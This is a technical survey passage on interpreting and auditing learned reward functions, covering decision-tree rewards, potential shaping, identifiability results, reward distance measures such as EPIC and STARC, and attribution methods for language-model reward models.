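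Dividing a run's score equally among its steps can credit the wrong box. Suppose two ten-step runs score 10 and 0. The first spends five steps in box X and five in box Y, and the second spends all ten in Y. Each step gets a share of 1 in the first run and 0 in the second. Averaging the shares in each box gives X a reward of 1 and Y a reward of 5/15, or about 0.33, although time in Y may have contributed nothing.

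Bewley and Lecue found a real fault of this kind in a task where a car has to drive to a randomly placed goal. They learned the reward from the preferences of 62 people, and some of the resulting agents ignored the goal and drove straight ahead. The researchers could see why from the tree. Its first two splits sensibly rewarded being near the goal, but others penalised leaving a narrow corridor straight ahead of the starting point and rewarded facing away from the goal. The car always started facing right, so it reached the goal more often when the goal lay in that direction, and most successful runs in the data were therefore straight drives.

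Besides the diagram of the tree, a reader can look at a map of its boxes, coloured by reward, or at a report card that lists the boxes an episode passed through. In the car task, two late episodes were both in the top tenth by learned reward. Their report cards showed that in one the car had approached the goal, while in the other it had stayed in a single box the whole time, driving forward with the goal behind it. A report card is a state attribution that also explains the reward, because it gives the reward at each step and the rule that produced it.

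In a spacecraft landing task, a tree learned from one person's preferences gave a high reward for being close to the ground at any speed, and the craft crashed. Bewley and Lecue then spread the same number of labels over longer training. The new tree penalised descending faster than a certain speed, and the landings became softer. In both tasks, the agents had already misbehaved before anyone read the tree, so the trees helped diagnose known faults rather than discover them.

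Agents trained on trees learned from about 600 program-generated preferences matched agents trained on the true reward in two of four tasks and did slightly worse in the other two. Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2023) later used trees to judge how well a simulated pilot handles a fast jet, and found them competitive with neural reward models on synthetic preferences.

Some evidence suggests that experts can use such a reward. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez (2020), in *Interpretable Batch IRL to Extract Clinician Goals in ICU Hypotension*, learned a reward from the treatment of patients with low blood pressure, and divided each measurement into ranges, as a clinician would. A clinical expert could identify which parts made sense, including features he might have forgotten to list himself, and which were perhaps artefacts.

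### Trees that read pictures

A threshold on a speed or a distance is easy to understand, but a threshold on one pixel of an Atari frame means almost nothing. Kalra and Brown (2023), in *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, therefore let every branching point look at the whole input. A branching point sends an input x to the left with probability

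p = σ(β(x · w + b)),

where w and b are learned, β controls how sharp the decision is, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. For Atari frames, a convolutional layer comes first. The reward is the average of the rewards at the leaves, weighted by the probability of reaching each one. Because these probabilities change smoothly, ordinary training with the Bradley-Terry loss can adjust the whole tree at once.

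After training, an agent can receive either this average (the soft reward) or the value of the most probable leaf (the hard reward). If an input has an 80% chance of reaching a leaf worth 1 and a 20% chance of reaching one worth 0, the soft reward is 0.8 and the hard reward is 1. Only the hard reward comes from a single path that a reader can trace.

Kalra and Brown's clearest example is CartPole, in which a cart has to balance a pole without leaving its track. The true reward requires the pole to stay nearly upright and the cart to stay within 2.4 units of the centre. But in training runs with random actions, the pole usually fell long before the cart got that far. A tree with three branching points learned to reward small pole angles, but no branch captured the limit on the cart's position.

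Agents trained on the hard reward still achieved the maximum score of 200, so watching them would not have exposed the fault. When the cart started near the edge of the track, their score dropped to 7.7, compared with 172.0 for agents trained on the true reward. A neural reward model had the same weakness and scored 20.7. This is better evidence for trees than the car task, because a reader could see the fault in the tree before anyone trained an agent. But the tree had only two inputs, and Kalra and Brown had designed the experiment to bias the data in this way.

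In grids where each square shows a handwritten digit and the reward is the digit's value, the soft reward produced 98.06% of the best possible return with digits up to 3 and 97.3% with digits up to 9. Neural models reached 99.5% and 97.7%, and the hard reward reached 95.27% and 92.9%. With digits up to 3, maps of how each pixel changes the routing let a reader recognise the shapes that each branching point responded to. Digits up to 9 required a deeper tree, which Kalra and Brown found hard to interpret.

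Two Atari games were harder still. Kalra and Brown compared the trees with T-REX, whose reward model is a neural network, by averaging the middle half of the scores. With the soft reward, the best tree scored 29.3 in Breakout, against 48.9 for T-REX, and 94.9 in BeamRider, against 254.9. With the hard reward, which is the readable version, the best scores fell to 16.6 and 64.1.

One can see what a branching point does in these games by sorting frames by the probability of going left and looking at the two extremes. This showed that the Breakout tree rewarded frames in which bricks were missing instead of the moment when the ball hits one. In BeamRider, the tree gave a high reward to frames in which the player was about to hit an enemy, but 0 to frames with the yellow flash of an enemy exploding. The screen also flashes when the player loses a life, and the tree apparently did not distinguish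 the two events. Agents trained on these trees moved to one side of the screen, stayed alive and never fired. Agents trained with T-REX did the same, but its network, unlike the trees, gave no advance sign of the problem.

Zhang and Kashima's state weights had also singled out the flashing screen in BeamRider, but their ranking did not show whether it raised or lowered the reward. The tree did show the direction, but the resulting reward model was much weaker, and someone still had to interpret the frames at each branching point. For models that judge text, *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) takes a different approach to naming what affects the reward, building the reward from concepts such as helpfulness and correctness.

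### Stand-ins for an existing reward

All these trees replace the neural reward model. One can instead keep the network and fit a tree to its outputs, so that the tree only describes the network. Russell and Santos did this in 2019, according to Wehner and colleagues, and Kalra and Brown propose it as future work for networks that are known to cause problems. LIME, a common tool for explaining predictions, approximates the network only near a given input. It samples nearby inputs and fits a linear formula to the network's outputs for them.

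*DT-PBO* (2025), which learns a tree directly from comparisons, argues that approximations made after training cannot guarantee faithfulness to the original model. Even a high rate of agreement doesn't guarantee it. In the example of the dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes, suppose a network rewards the light and ignores the brake. A tree fitted to its outputs on the training data could split on either one and agree with the network every time. If it split on the brake, an auditor would read "reward braking" and approve a faulty reward.

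The ambiguity matters less when the tree is the reward function. If it splits on the brake, the agent is in fact rewarded for braking. When the tree only approximates the reward function, fitting it to made-up inputs in which the brake and the light occur separately can make it more reliable, but this requires already suspecting the light.

LIME may expose this fault if its samples vary the two features independently. It would miss the fault in Tien and colleagues' feeding robot, because samples taken in front of the patient's face would give the same linear formula for the correct and faulty rewards. A tree fitted to positions on both sides of the mouth could reveal the difference.

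### Using explanations to repair a reward

An explanation may be more useful if the reader can respond to it. *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2023) describes a self-driving car trained on runs in which drivers stop for people walking dogs and no dog appears alone. Two rewards fit these runs equally well, one for stopping for people with dogs and one for stopping for people or dogs, but only the second would make the car stop for a stray dog.

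Their method starts from ranked trajectories and estimates how probable each candidate reward function is. It shows a tester the most probable candidate's reward for some state, along with an input attribution. If the attribution gives dogs a suspiciously low score, the tester rejects the explanation and either supplies the correct attribution or chooses the better of two attributions from different candidates. The method rules out candidates that contradict this feedback, and repeats the process until a candidate passes every test. For neural networks, it adds a term to the training loss that pulls the network's attributions towards the approved ones. The tester can catch the fault in a state from the training data, without thinking of a stray dog.

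Mahmud and colleagues calculate how much feedback is needed to identify a linear reward, which multiplies each feature by a fixed number and adds up the results. The gradient of a linear reward is the same list of numbers in every state, so one correct gradient from the tester reveals the whole reward function. This saves little work, because the tester is in effect writing the reward function by hand. Choosing between two attributions is easier for the tester. If the pairs are random, each choice halves the set of remaining candidates on average, so seven choices remove about 99% of them. An unsigned saliency map leaves up to 2ᵈ possibilities for d features, because each feature could raise or lower the reward.

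They tested the method in five small environments whose training data contained misleading correlations. The table gives the average true reward of the trained agents when the tester chose between pairs of explanations.

| Environment | No explanations | Signed gradients | Unsigned saliency | LIME | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding water | −6.33 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
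| Stopping for people and dogs | −4.19 | −2.01 | −15.6 | −2.01 | −2.00 |
| Avoiding lava | −7.72 | −2.50 | −5.50 | −2.50 | −2.50 |
| Choosing safe roads | −6.20 | −4.41 | −4.51 | −5.07 | −3.58 |
| Collecting coins | 0.00 | 29.11 | 28.57 | 29.34 | 29.34 |

Signed gradients brought the agents close to the optimum almost everywhere. In the environment with dogs, unsigned saliency did much worse than no explanation. It showed that dogs mattered but not whether meeting one was good or bad, so feedback on it could favour a reward with the wrong sign. This is some of the most direct evidence that leaving out the sign, as most saliency maps do, can cause harm.

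The method with no explanations also received less information, since no tester corrected it. More data of the same kind would not have closed the gap, because the method's accuracy stopped improving beyond 128 trajectories for linear rewards and 1,024 for neural networks. The gains must therefore come from the tester's knowledge of the task, which the explanations allow the tester to pass on. Mahmud and colleagues report no trials with human testers, who would have to recognise a correct attribution. It may be reasonable to expect this when the features have names like "dog", but much less so for pixels. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) reverses the order by asking users to give reasons along with their preferences.

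As with saliency maps, someone has to decide which states to ask about. Mahmud and colleagues let the tester pick states or draw them at random, and leave automatic selection to future work. State weights could supply candidates from long runs, but they mainly pick out states that strongly affect the prediction. They would be little help with a fault like the one in CartPole, where the learned reward did not account for the edge of the track, so the states near it would not stand out.

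## Does the data fix which states carry the reward?

Saliency maps, state weights and decision trees explain the values that one reward function returns. But very different reward functions can lead to the same best policies and fit the same preferences equally well. Training produces one of them partly by chance, so the reward that the learned function assigns to each state can be partly arbitrary.

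### One run with two rankings

In a made-up example, an agent moves from A to B to C and then to a goal, where the run ends. The last step earns a reward of 1, the other steps earn 0, and there is no discounting. Potential shaping adds Φ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from s to s', where Φ is the potential assigned to each state. If the potentials of A, B, C and the goal are 0, 0.4, 0.8 and 0, the rewards change as follows.

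| Step | Original reward | Added by shaping | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 0.4 − 0 = 0.4 | 0.4 |
| B to C | 0 | 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 | 0.4 |
| C to goal | 1 | 0 − 0.8 = −0.8 | 0.2 |

The return is 1 in both cases, but the last step ranks first under the original reward and last under the new one. The order of the Shapley values also reverses, because they equal the rewards when the return is a plain sum. Each ranking correctly describes its own reward function.

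Shaping changes the return of a run only by an amount that depends on where the run starts, provided that any final state has a potential of 0. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that shaping therefore never changes which policies are best, whatever the environment. They also proved a converse: for any other function added to the reward, there is some reward and some environment in which none of the old best policies is still best (recounted in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020). Multiplying all rewards by a positive number also keeps the best policies the same but, unlike shaping, it never changes how the steps rank by reward.

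### Where zero lies

An even simpler change, subtracting 1 from every reward, can go undetected in preference data. It turns rewards of 0, 0, 1 into −1, −1, 0. If steps are ranked by absolute reward, so that large penalties count as much as large rewards, the last step moves from top to bottom. But if the judge always compares three-step segments, every return falls by 3. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two returns, so every predicted preference stays the same, and no number of such comparisons could reveal the shift.

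A ranking by absolute reward, like the one Zhang and Kashima compare their weights with, is therefore meaningful only if something other than the preferences fixes the zero point. Their sparsity penalty tends to fix it by favouring functions that are near 0 on most states, but this is the designers' choice rather than anything the judge expressed.

Subtracting 1 from every reward doesn't change which behavior is best when all runs have the same length. In an endless discounted task, it is a form of potential-based shaping. With γ at 0.9, a potential of 10 in every state adds 9 − 10 = −1 to each step. This equivalence fails if the run can end, because the final state must have a potential of 0. The subtraction can then change what the agent does. Suppose the agent at A can also take an exit that ends the run after one step with a reward of 0. Under the original rewards, the goal is worth 1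 and the exit 0. After the subtraction, the goal is worth −2 and the exit −1, so the agent takes the exit. Adding a constant instead may lead the agent to put off finishing, because each further step adds reward.

*DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks for reward learning, includes two that isolate this problem. The agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or enter a third state that ends the episode. Every reward is 1 in the first task and −1 in the second. An algorithm that learns negative rewards everywhere does well on the second task and badly on the first, whatever else it has learned. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) describes the same bias in adversarial imitation methods. A learned reward that is always positive acts as a bonus for staying alive, which is often enough for an agent to solve the task. The reward in AIRL tends to be negative early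 in training, so agents often end their episodes early to avoid further penalties.

### What each kind of data leaves open

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out how much each kind of data can determine about the reward function. They assume unlimited data and a learner whose assumptions about the expert or judge are correct, so no algorithm can resolve the remaining ambiguity from the same kind of data. A reward function is called *partially identifiable* when the data narrows it down to a set of candidates but not to a single one.

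| Data | Changes to the reward that the data cannot detect |
|---|---|
| An optimal expert's choice in every state | any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| The choices of an expert who errs less often when errors cost more | potential shaping; moving reward between chance outcomes |
| Exact returns of complete runs | shaping with a potential of 0 at the start; rewards of unreachable transitions |
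| Noisy comparisons of complete runs | shaping with the same potential at every start; rewards of unreachable transitions |
| Noisy comparisons of segments of any length | rewards of impossible transitions |

The rewards 0, 0, 1 and 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 differ by potential-based shaping with a potential of 0 at the start, so even someone who knew the exact return of every complete run could not tell which was the true reward.

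Credit can also be arbitrary because reward can be moved between chance outcomes without changing the best policy. Suppose an action leads to X or Y with equal probability. Rewards of 1 for X and 0 for Y have the same average as 0 for X and 1 for Y, so the best policy is the same even though the credit has moved from X to Y. This becomes dangerous if the probabilities change in a new environment. Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward function learned from such data can then assign practically any expected reward to the affected action.

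The last row of the table suggests that comparisons of segments can distinguish the original rewards from the shaped ones. A judge who compares the step from A to B with the step from C to the goal would prefer the first with probability 0.27 under the original rewards and 0.55 under the shaped ones, so enough comparisons would show which rewards are right. The judge's errors help because they become rarer as the gap between the returns widens, so their frequency reveals the size of the gap. If the judge always chose the better segment, the data would give only the order of the returns.

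But the result allows comparisons between segments of any length, including a single step against an empty segment, which fixes the zero point. Skalse and colleagues left the effect of a minimum and maximum length to future work. In practice, segments usually have equal length, and preferences can then leave more than a constant undetermined. Suppose an agent moves one square per step on a grid coloured like a chessboard, without discounting. Adding 5 to the reward for every move from a black square and subtracting 5 for every move from a white one leaves the total over an even number of steps unchanged. This is potential shaping with a potential of 5 on the white squares. If all segments have 60 steps, every preference stays the same, although half the moves gain credit and half lose it.

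### Judges who compare decisions

These results also assume that judges add up the rewards within a segment. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) doubt this in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. In one of their illustrations, one car is speeding towards a wall but has not yet hit it, while another escapes a crash with a scrape. Only the scrape reduces the reward, so the sum favours the car that is about to crash, though most people would probably prefer the one that escapes. Knox and colleagues propose that judges respond to *regret*, which is how much return the agent's decisions gave up compared with the best available ones. Regret predicted the human preferences they collected in a grid world better than the sum of rewards did.

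Knox and colleagues also prove that, with unlimited data, preferences based on regret identify a reward with the same best policies as the true one, while preferences based on summed reward may not if runs can differ in length. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports this problem in an experiment with people. Adding preferences over suitable pairs of segments helped the model based on sums but made little difference to the model based on regret, which does not have the problem of the constant.

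*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that if people judge by regret but the engineer fits an ordinary sum of rewards, the network learns an approximation of the *optimal advantage* instead of the reward. The optimal advantage is 0 for a best action and negative for any other, by the amount of return the action loses. This function is a shaped version of the true reward, with the value of each state as its potential, so the best policies stay the same.

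In the chain, A, B and C all have a value of 1 because the agent can still reach the goal from each of them, so all three steps on the way to the goal have an advantage of 0. A step into a pit with no way out would have an advantage of −1. State attribution would therefore find nothing important in a successful run and would mark only mistakes. Someone who reads the function as a reward might conclude that it gives no reward for reaching the goal.

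A network will only approximate these values, and Knox and colleagues find that errors matter when the best action in some state does not get exactly 0. The harm then depends on loops in the environment. If the learned values around a loop add up to more than 0, the agent gains by repeating it, as it does when a constant is added to every step.

### Searching for the simplest equivalent

Jenner and Gleave use this freedom to look for a shaped version of a reward that is sparse or smooth, a step they call *preprocessing*. They represent the potential as a table in small grids and as a small network or a linear function elsewhere, and adjust it by gradient descent to minimise a loss. The loss for sparsity is the average of |r| or of log(1 + |r|), and the loss for smoothness is the average change in reward from one step to the next. The method needs only the reward model's outputs, so it works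 with any architecture.

The chain shows how much depends on the choice of cost. If the potentials of A and the goal are held at 0, the three rewards must add up to 1. The plain sparsity cost, which sums absolute values, is 1 on this run for both 0, 0, 1 and 0.4, 0.4, 0.2. The logarithmic version is about 0.69 for the first and 0.86 for the second, so it favors the first, which is the original reward. The smoothness cost is 1 for the first and 0.2 for the second, and it is lowest when every step has a reward of one third. One search therefore gives all the credit to the last step, while the other spreads it equally over the three. Jenner and Gleave recommend showing the user several such versions, since a reward can be simple in more than one way.

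In Jenner and Gleave's grids, the searches ran over every possible transition. Besides a reward for a single goal square, they tried a non-sparse reward for following a diagonal path. They obscured it with shaping, and the search still recovered something close to it. Their other test was mountain car, in which a car has to get up a hill. They learned one reward from synthetic preferences based on the true reward, and another from preferences based on a heavily shaped version, to imitate judges who reward progress. Both learned rewards were noisy. Preprocessing made them clearly simpler, especially the one learned from the shaped version, and optimizing for sparsity worked better than optimizing for smoothness.

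When Jenner and Gleave shaped the true reward by hand, the same search removed the shaping and left no noise. They therefore think the noise that remained in the learned reward shows real errors in what the network learned. In the grids, rewards learned from preferences or by AIRL stayed hard to read, so they similarly conclude that these rewards are probably not just the true reward with shaping added, which the search could have removed.

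The choice of transitions matters as much as the choice of cost function. If the search uses only the runs of one deterministic expert in a deterministic environment, a potential equal to the expert's future return turns every reward on those runs into 0. This follows from the algebra, though a simple potential function may be unable to represent that return. A very flexible search on narrow data could therefore remove the differences in reward between states that it is supposed to reveal.

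### Measuring the distance between rewards

Preprocessing looks for the simplest member of a class of equivalent rewards. Gleave and colleagues instead compare two classes. Their measure, EPIC, converts each reward function into a standard form that is the same for all its shaped versions:

C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S') − R(s, A, S') − γR(S, A, S')],

where E is an average over randomly drawn states S and S' and actions A. Raising the potential of s lowers the reward for leaving s by any route. It lowers the average reward for leaving s just as much, and since the formula subtracts that average, the change cancels. The term γR(s', A, S') cancels changes in the potential of s' in the same way, and the last term removes any constant. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a sample of transitions. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which ignores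 scale and runs from 0 for equivalent rewards to 1 for opposite ones.

Gleave and colleagues tested whether this distance predicts how well agents do. In PointMaze, an agent has to get around a wall to reach a goal. They learned rewards in several ways, trained agents on them, and measured their true return in the original maze and in one with the wall moved.

| Reward | Distance from true reward | True return, original maze | True return, changed maze |
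|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Regression | 0.03 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Preferences | 0.06 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.40 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 0.89 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| "Mirage" | 0.40 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Reward functions a small distance from the true reward tend to produce good returns, even in the changed maze. Mirage is a reward function built to defeat the test. It matches the true reward except near one remote spot, where it gives more reward than at the goal. Its distance from the true reward is 0.40 on a sample that mixes expert and random runs, but only 0.00005 on expert runs alone, because the expert never goes near the spot. Every method that tests a reward model from outside can likewise miss errors in states its sample doesn't cover.

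Adding a constant to every reward also leaves the EPIC distance unchanged. The distance between the rewards 0, 0, 1 and −1, −1, 0 is 0, although an agent that can leave early would behave differently under the two. The theory assumes endless runs, so a distance of 0 does not prove equivalence when a simulator stops episodes early.

Later measures use different transitions and ignore different transformations of the reward. The standard form in EPIC averages over pairs of states that no action connects, so it evaluates the reward network on inputs far from its training data. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) identifies this as a source of inaccurate values and introduces DARD, a measure that uses transitions closer to what the environment allows.

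*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) also ignores differences that only move reward between chance outcomes. Its distances are 0 exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order, and they give both upper and lower bounds on the worst possible loss. This guarantee is stronger because the measure is tied to one environment. Gleave and colleagues point out that no distance can give a lower bound on the loss in all environments, because in some the agent's actions make no difference. In small random environments with 49,152 pairs of rewards, the correlation between distance and actual loss was 0.856 for a STARC measure, 0.782 for DARD and 0.778 for EPIC.

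STARC distances estimated from samples can be inaccurate. In the Reacher arm task, the estimated distance between the true reward and a shaped version of it was 0.90, when it should have been 0. The opposite reward came out at 1.71, and the four rewards tested were ranked as expected, so the estimates were usable only for comparison. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, object that the best STARC measures need value estimates, which can take about as much computation as training a policy. They also stress that a sample contains few of the conceivable transitions. A 10-by-10 grid has at least 10,000, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400. Their measure, SRRD, adds more averages to the standard form to handle these gaps, and they report that it groups rewards inferred from the same agent better than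 earlier measures do.

None of these distances explains a reward. A distance of 0.4 could come from one dangerous spot, as in Mirage, or from small errors everywhere, and we can't tell which from the distance alone. Where there is no true reward, Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing several learned rewards with one another and interpreting one from a large cluster as representative of the rest, on the grounds that a large cluster is more likely to be right. This would help against errors that differ from model to model, but models trained on the same data may all reward the dashboard light instead of the braking, and they would form a tight cluster too.

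### The network's numbers or the equivalent rewards

An explanation can describe the numbers that the network returns, or only what all equivalent rewards have in common. The main reason to describe the network's numbers is that the agent trains on them. Shaping preserves the best policy, but real algorithms often fail to find it, and Jenner and Gleave concede that shaping can make the search easier or harder, so two equivalent rewards may produce different agents. Whether two rewards are equivalent also depends on how they are used. Adding a constant to the reward is harmless unless episodes can end early, and reward can move between chance outcomes only as long as their probabilities stay fixed. Anyone can also check a claim about the network's output by querying the network.

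On the other hand, a ranking that would reverse under harmless shaping is little evidence of what the judges wanted or what the best agent would do. Two networks trained on the same preferences could rank the steps of a run differently but rank all policies the same. Describing the reward values can also raise false alarms, as with the grid reward that was wrong almost everywhere but still trained a good policy.

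Crediting each action with its advantage under a fixed policy gives the same result for all shaped versions of a reward, because shaping changes the reward and the state values by amounts that cancel. The standard form that STARC uses in its experiments is this advantage for a policy that acts at random, although Skalse and colleagues use it only to measure distances. As an explanation, it would have two drawbacks. It needs an environment and a policy, so it loses the independence from the agent that made rewards attractive to study. It also credits actions instead of the states that people care about.

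For most audits, the network's own scores seem the better starting point, because they are what the agent will receive. But a statement such as "the model values state C most" needs a further quick check. The auditor can subtract a constant from the scores, or add shaping terms from a few potential functions, and compute the ranking again. If the order changes, the statement holds for that network's scores but not for the goal behind them. Subtracting a constant doesn't affect the counterfactual pairs of Wehner and colleagues, because they compare the difference between two average rewards and the constant cancels. Shaping can still alter that difference if the two stretches end in different states.

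## How are the reward models of language models explained?

Most of the reward functions discussed so far score every step of a run, but a reward model used to train a language model reads a prompt and a complete response and returns one score for the whole response. It is usually a language model whose last layer outputs a single number instead of predicting the next word. Engineers fit it to people's choices between two responses to the same prompt, using the Bradley-Terry formula.

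*SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes text generation as a control task. The state is the prompt plus the text written so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and the reward model gives its score at the last token. Every earlier token gets 0, apart from a small penalty for drifting away from the language model's original behaviour. Ignoring that penalty, a plot of the scores for a 300-token response would show 299 zeros followed by a single score, so any state attribution has to be constructed separately.

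Text is simpler than most control tasks in that the next state is always the old text plus the chosen token, so reward cannot be moved between chance outcomes. Other problems get worse. Judges compare complete responses, so their choices don't show how to divide the credit within a text, and any division that adds up to the model's score leaves the same policies best. The choices also determine the score only up to a constant for each prompt, because judges never compare responses to different prompts. Finally, the score is not a sum of separate contributions from each token. The word "not" can reverse what the rest of a sentence contributes, so Shapley values and leave-one-out values can disagree, as they did for the key and the treasure.

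### Dividing one score among the tokens

Using attention to divide the score among tokens takes the least computation. Attention-Based Credit, introduced by Chan and others in 2024, gives each token a share of the score in proportion to its attention in the reward model's last layer. Cao and colleagues object that earlier layers also do much of the processing, and that attention is never negative, so the method cannot show that a token counted against a good response. Their example is a film review that calls some scenes "disturbing to sit through" but praises a "powerful and moving story". Attention gives a large share of the credit to the review's final full stop.

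Their own method estimates Shapley values by scoring versions of the response with some words blanked out. In the review, "moving" gets 4.0 and "powerful" 2.2, while all four words of "disturbing to sit through" get negative values. To limit the number of queries, the method can treat phrases or whole sentences as the players. It also uses Owen values, a variant of Shapley values that adds or removes other groups of words only as blocks.

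The zero point is again a problem in *SCAR*, which defines the value of an empty response as 0, whatever score the reward model would give it. Adding 5 to all the model's scores would not change any preference, but in a response with ten players it would raise each player's credit by 0.5. A phrase with a credit of −0.3 would then have one of +0.2. Cao and colleagues do not discuss this consequence of their definition. Scoring the empty response with the reward model as well would solve the problem, because the constant would cancel.

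Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, use gradients. They start from a process reward model, which scores each step of a worked solution, and want to know how much each token in a step affects its score. The exact answer would require replacing one token at a time with a neutral "null" token and querying the model again. They estimate it for all tokens at once:

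influence of token i ≈ (gradient of the score with respect to eᵢ) · (eᵢ − e_null),

where eᵢ is the embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token inside the network. This needs one pass forward and one back, but like a gradient map it can miss a dependence where the slope is near 0.

Wu and colleagues then give extra reward to the most influential tokens of a correct step and an extra penalty to those of a faulty step. They test the resulting rewards by training a language model on them and measuring its accuracy on seven sets of mathematics problems.

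| Reward used in training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Final answer only | 48.0% |
| Final answer and step scores | 50.6% |
| With token influence, null = padding token | 53.8% |
| With token influence, null = average of the vocabulary | 52.5% |
| With token influence, null = all zeros | 51.4% |
| With token influence, null = marker that ends a response | 50.3% |

The choice of null token alone can cancel the whole benefit of going from steps to tokens. Wu and colleagues suggest that the end marker works poorly as a null token because it is closely tied to whether a response is complete, which affects the model's output. Shapley values in control tasks likewise depend on how missing parts are treated.

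The method also ignores the sign of the influence, so in a correct step, a token that lowered the score gets extra reward if its influence was large. A version that keeps the sign describes the reward model more accurately, but it trained a worse language model (52.6%). The signed version did better in the control tasks of Mahmud and colleagues, but they used attributions to correct a reward function, not to speed up training. As with Hindsight PRIOR, better training is weak evidence that an explanation is accurate.

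The results in *SCAR* have the same limitation. On a summarisation task, agents trained with Shapley credit reached an average score of 4.35 from the reward model, against 1.60 for agents trained with the ordinary single score. A separate language model judged their summaries better in 61.2% of comparisons. On film reviews, however, spreading the score evenly over all tokens raised the average from 6.86 to 7.73, although an even spread explains nothing. *Grad2Reward* (2026) applies gradients to a language model that acts as the judge, and turns the attributions into shares with softmax. Like attention, softmax gives every token credit of the same sign.

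Another approach uses single-token responses, so there is no need to divide the score. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) scores every token in the vocabulary as a response to a prompt and examines the highest- and lowest-scoring tokens. The rankings of ten reward models differed starkly, even between models from the same developer. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) uses the same technique and traces some of the differences to the language models on which the reward models were built. Additional reward models trained with the source and amount of preference data held constant showed the same inherited biases. Part of what a reward model rewards may therefore not come from the judges or their comparisons. Single-token responses are unlike most of what a reward model scores, however, so these rankings are a better guide to its general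 leanings than to its score for a long response.

### Reading the score inside the network

Nadaf's software library, reward-lens, attributes the score to parts of the network instead of parts of the text. It relies on the simplicity of the last step. At the final token, the network ends up with a vector h, and the score is

r = w · h + b,

where w is the weight vector of the reward head, the layer that produces the number. The vector h is itself a running total. It starts as the token's embedding, and each layer adds two vectors, one from its attention component and one from its MLP, a small network that processes each position separately. Multiplying each of these vectors by w therefore splits the score into one contribution per component. (The network also rescales h at the end, which the formula treats as part of w.)

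Suppose w is (1, 2), the total starts at (0.5, 0), the first layer adds (1, 0) and the second adds (0, 1). The contributions are 0.5, 1 and 2. Multiplying the running total by w at the start and after each layer instead gives 0.5, 1.5 and 3.5. Nadaf calls this the Reward Lens and uses it to find how deep in the network the gap between a preferred and a rejected response reaches half its final size.

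He tested two public reward models, each with 32 layers, on about 695 pairs of responses from a standard benchmark. In Skywork, which has a single reward head, the gap reached half its size about 90% of the way through the network. In ArmoRM, which combines scores for 19 objectives with weights that depend on the prompt, the gap reached half its size 64% to 78% of the way through, with much more variation between pairs. In both models, the last MLP was among the ten largest contributors in at least 192 of 200 pairs for each of helpfulness, safety and correctness. However, the contributions for ArmoRM use the average of the 19 directions, so they do not add up to the model's score for a particular prompt.

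A large contribution from a component does not prove that the score depends on that component. Nadaf measured dependence with *activation patching*. He ran the model on the preferred response, replaced one component's output with its output for the rejected response, let the later layers recompute, and recorded the change in the score. He did this for all 64 attention and MLP components and ranked them by the change. He then used rank correlation to compare this ranking with the ranking by contribution, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 would mean no agreement.

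| Pair taken from | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

In the Skywork helpfulness pair, the last three MLPs contributed most (5.60, 1.90 and 0.91) but had almost no effect when patched. Patching the first two MLPs had the largest effects, at 30.31 and 11.53. Nadaf attributes this to redundancy, since other paths can make up for a late component but nothing downstream can replace an early one. The methods also differ by design, because a contribution counts only what a component adds directly to the final total, while a patch also includes everything that later layers do with its output.

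Each correlation comes from one pair of responses, so the comparison uses only six pairs, whereas the other results use 1,390 evaluations. Computing time is an obvious obstacle to testing more. Finding the contributions for one pair takes about 10 seconds, but patching all the components takes about 30 minutes, so patching every pair would occupy one processor for 29 days. Six pairs are enough to show that contributions can be badly misleading, but too few to estimate how often this happens.

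The patching results should also be read with some caution. On Skywork, the two responses in a helpfulness pair differed by 6.4 points on average, yet patching the first MLP moved the score by 30.31. Replacing the entire preferred response with the rejected one would move the score only by the difference between their scores. The much larger change suggests that the patch created a mixture of activations unlike anything the network normally processes. Atrey and colleagues made the same objection to blurred game frames. The library includes a check for such mixtures, but Nadaf used ordinary patching for this comparison.

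He also looked for concepts in Skywork by finding a direction in the network for each of six qualities, such as agreement or verbosity. The score rose linearly as he added more of a direction, which he takes as strong evidence that the model represents the concept as a direction. But for all six, the slope is 2.8 to 2.95 times the direction's alignment with w. By simple algebra, adding any direction close to the reward head gives such a constant ratio, whatever the direction means, so the linear increases may provide little evidence beyond the alignments. Confidence and hedging both raised the score, although they are near opposites, so their directions probably share something that the labels do not capture.

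### Sparse features

A single number inside a network rarely corresponds to one recognisable idea, so researchers use a *sparse autoencoder* to look for units that are easier to interpret. This small network learns to reconstruct a vector h as closely as possible by combining a few features from a dictionary of thousands. People, or more often another language model, then name each feature based on the texts that activate it.

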